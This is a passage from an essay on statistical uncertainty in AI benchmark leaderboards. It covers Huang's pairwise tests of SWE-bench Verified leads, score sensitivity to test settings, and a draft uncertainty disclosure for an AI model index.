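Huang's study uses item-level results to test which leads on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are settled. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from 12 software projects, and its leaderboard listed 134 systems. Two of the leading systems solved 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two problems. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten, giving each project equal weight. A lead counted as settled only if it was at least two percentage points, its 95% interval excluded zero, and the reweighting had not substantially changed the result.

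Only 5 of the 45 leads were settled. Another 39 were too small or too uncertain, and the remaining one depended on the weights. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, every interval included zero. The choice of weights probably made the results look worse, because it let a few problems from a small project have a large effect. But a two-problem lead would be hard to defend under any weights.

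Test settings can change a model's score by far more than the gaps between leading systems. o4-mini's success rate on tau2-bench's telecom tasks ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test. Epoch AI notes that benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). This makes it hard to explain why two organizations get different scores for the same model.

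A publisher can also look more certain by releasing less data. Huang found that all 66 pairs among the top 12 systems on the Open Agent leaderboard were settled, but its publisher had released only totals for each benchmark, so Huang could not include the uncertainty from individual tasks. A rule that required publishers to disclose only the uncertainty they knew about would give them a reason not to measure it.

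Huang recommends that leaderboards state exactly which system they tested, which tasks the score represents, who or what judged success, and how uncertainty affects close comparisons. They should also report cost separately instead of folding it into the ranking. Jo and Wilson propose an evaluation card on which researchers would record and justify their assumptions about capability.

Publishers of country rankings have had similar advice since 2008, when the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre issued the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*. It describes ten steps, from stating what the indicator should measure to presenting the results. One step is to vary the weights and other choices to see how much the ranks change. Another is to go back to the underlying data and show what drives each country's result. The handbook doesn't advise publishers to abandon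 single numbers, and AI companies could adopt most of its advice without developing new methods.

Some publishers of AI scores already do part of this. The data table for Epoch AI's index includes lower and upper confidence bounds. For benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI shows an interval of one standard error on each side of the score, which would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its graders in August, it told readers that rankings stayed "largely consistent". That is useful, though a count of the models that changed places would be better.

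### A disclosure for the Intelligence Index

The table is a draft of what Artificial Analysis could print with version 5 of its index, using the results it published on October 27, 2026.

| Item | Disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To compare language models on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, mostly in English text |
| Weights | 25% for each category. Nine benchmarks count for between 5% and 15% each |
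| What the score keeps | A model that is ahead on every component is ahead in total |
| What it loses | Which tests a model is good at. Six different models lead at least one of the nine. Cost is not included |
| Largest known residuals | Kimi K3.1 Pro (total 46) is first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini 4 Argon (total 50) is first on AutomationBench-AA |
| Does first place survive reweighting? | Not reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but Astra would lead if science counted for more than about 35% |

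The 35% figure comes from the scores on the two science tests. Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% on CritPt, the physics test, compared with 59% and 61% for Opus. With the index's weights, these scores average 66.6 for Astra and 59.8 for Opus. Opus is still a point ahead in total, so it must lead by about 3.6 points on average in the other three categories. If the weight of science rises and the other categories shrink in proportion, the two models tie when science reaches about 35% of the index.

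That figure is approximate because the published totals are rounded. The real gap could be from 0 to 2 points, which puts the threshold between 25% and 42%. Also, Astra's CritPt score comes from its high effort setting, while its total comes from the maximum setting.

Chance alone could account for the one-point lead. CritPt has only 40 questions in this version, and the two Terminal-Bench tests have 66 and 70 tasks. If the tasks in each test are a random sample of similar tasks, a model's total has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, excluding AA-Briefcase. Both models attempt the same tasks, which cancels some of the chance variation in the gap between them. But if their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap is still as large as that of either total.

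The residuals in the table are the weakest part of the draft, because a proper residual needs a prediction based on many models, and the announcement gives both a total and a Terminal-Bench-Science score for only six. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 5 points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science than a straight line fitted to those six points predicts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 67%, about 8 points above Astra's September score, even though its total is 11 points lower than Astra's. Terminal-Bench 4.0 isn't private, so the higher score could reflect real skill at terminal work, training on similar tasks, or both. Artificial Analysis has the unrounded results for every model it has tested, so it could replace all these estimates with exact figures.
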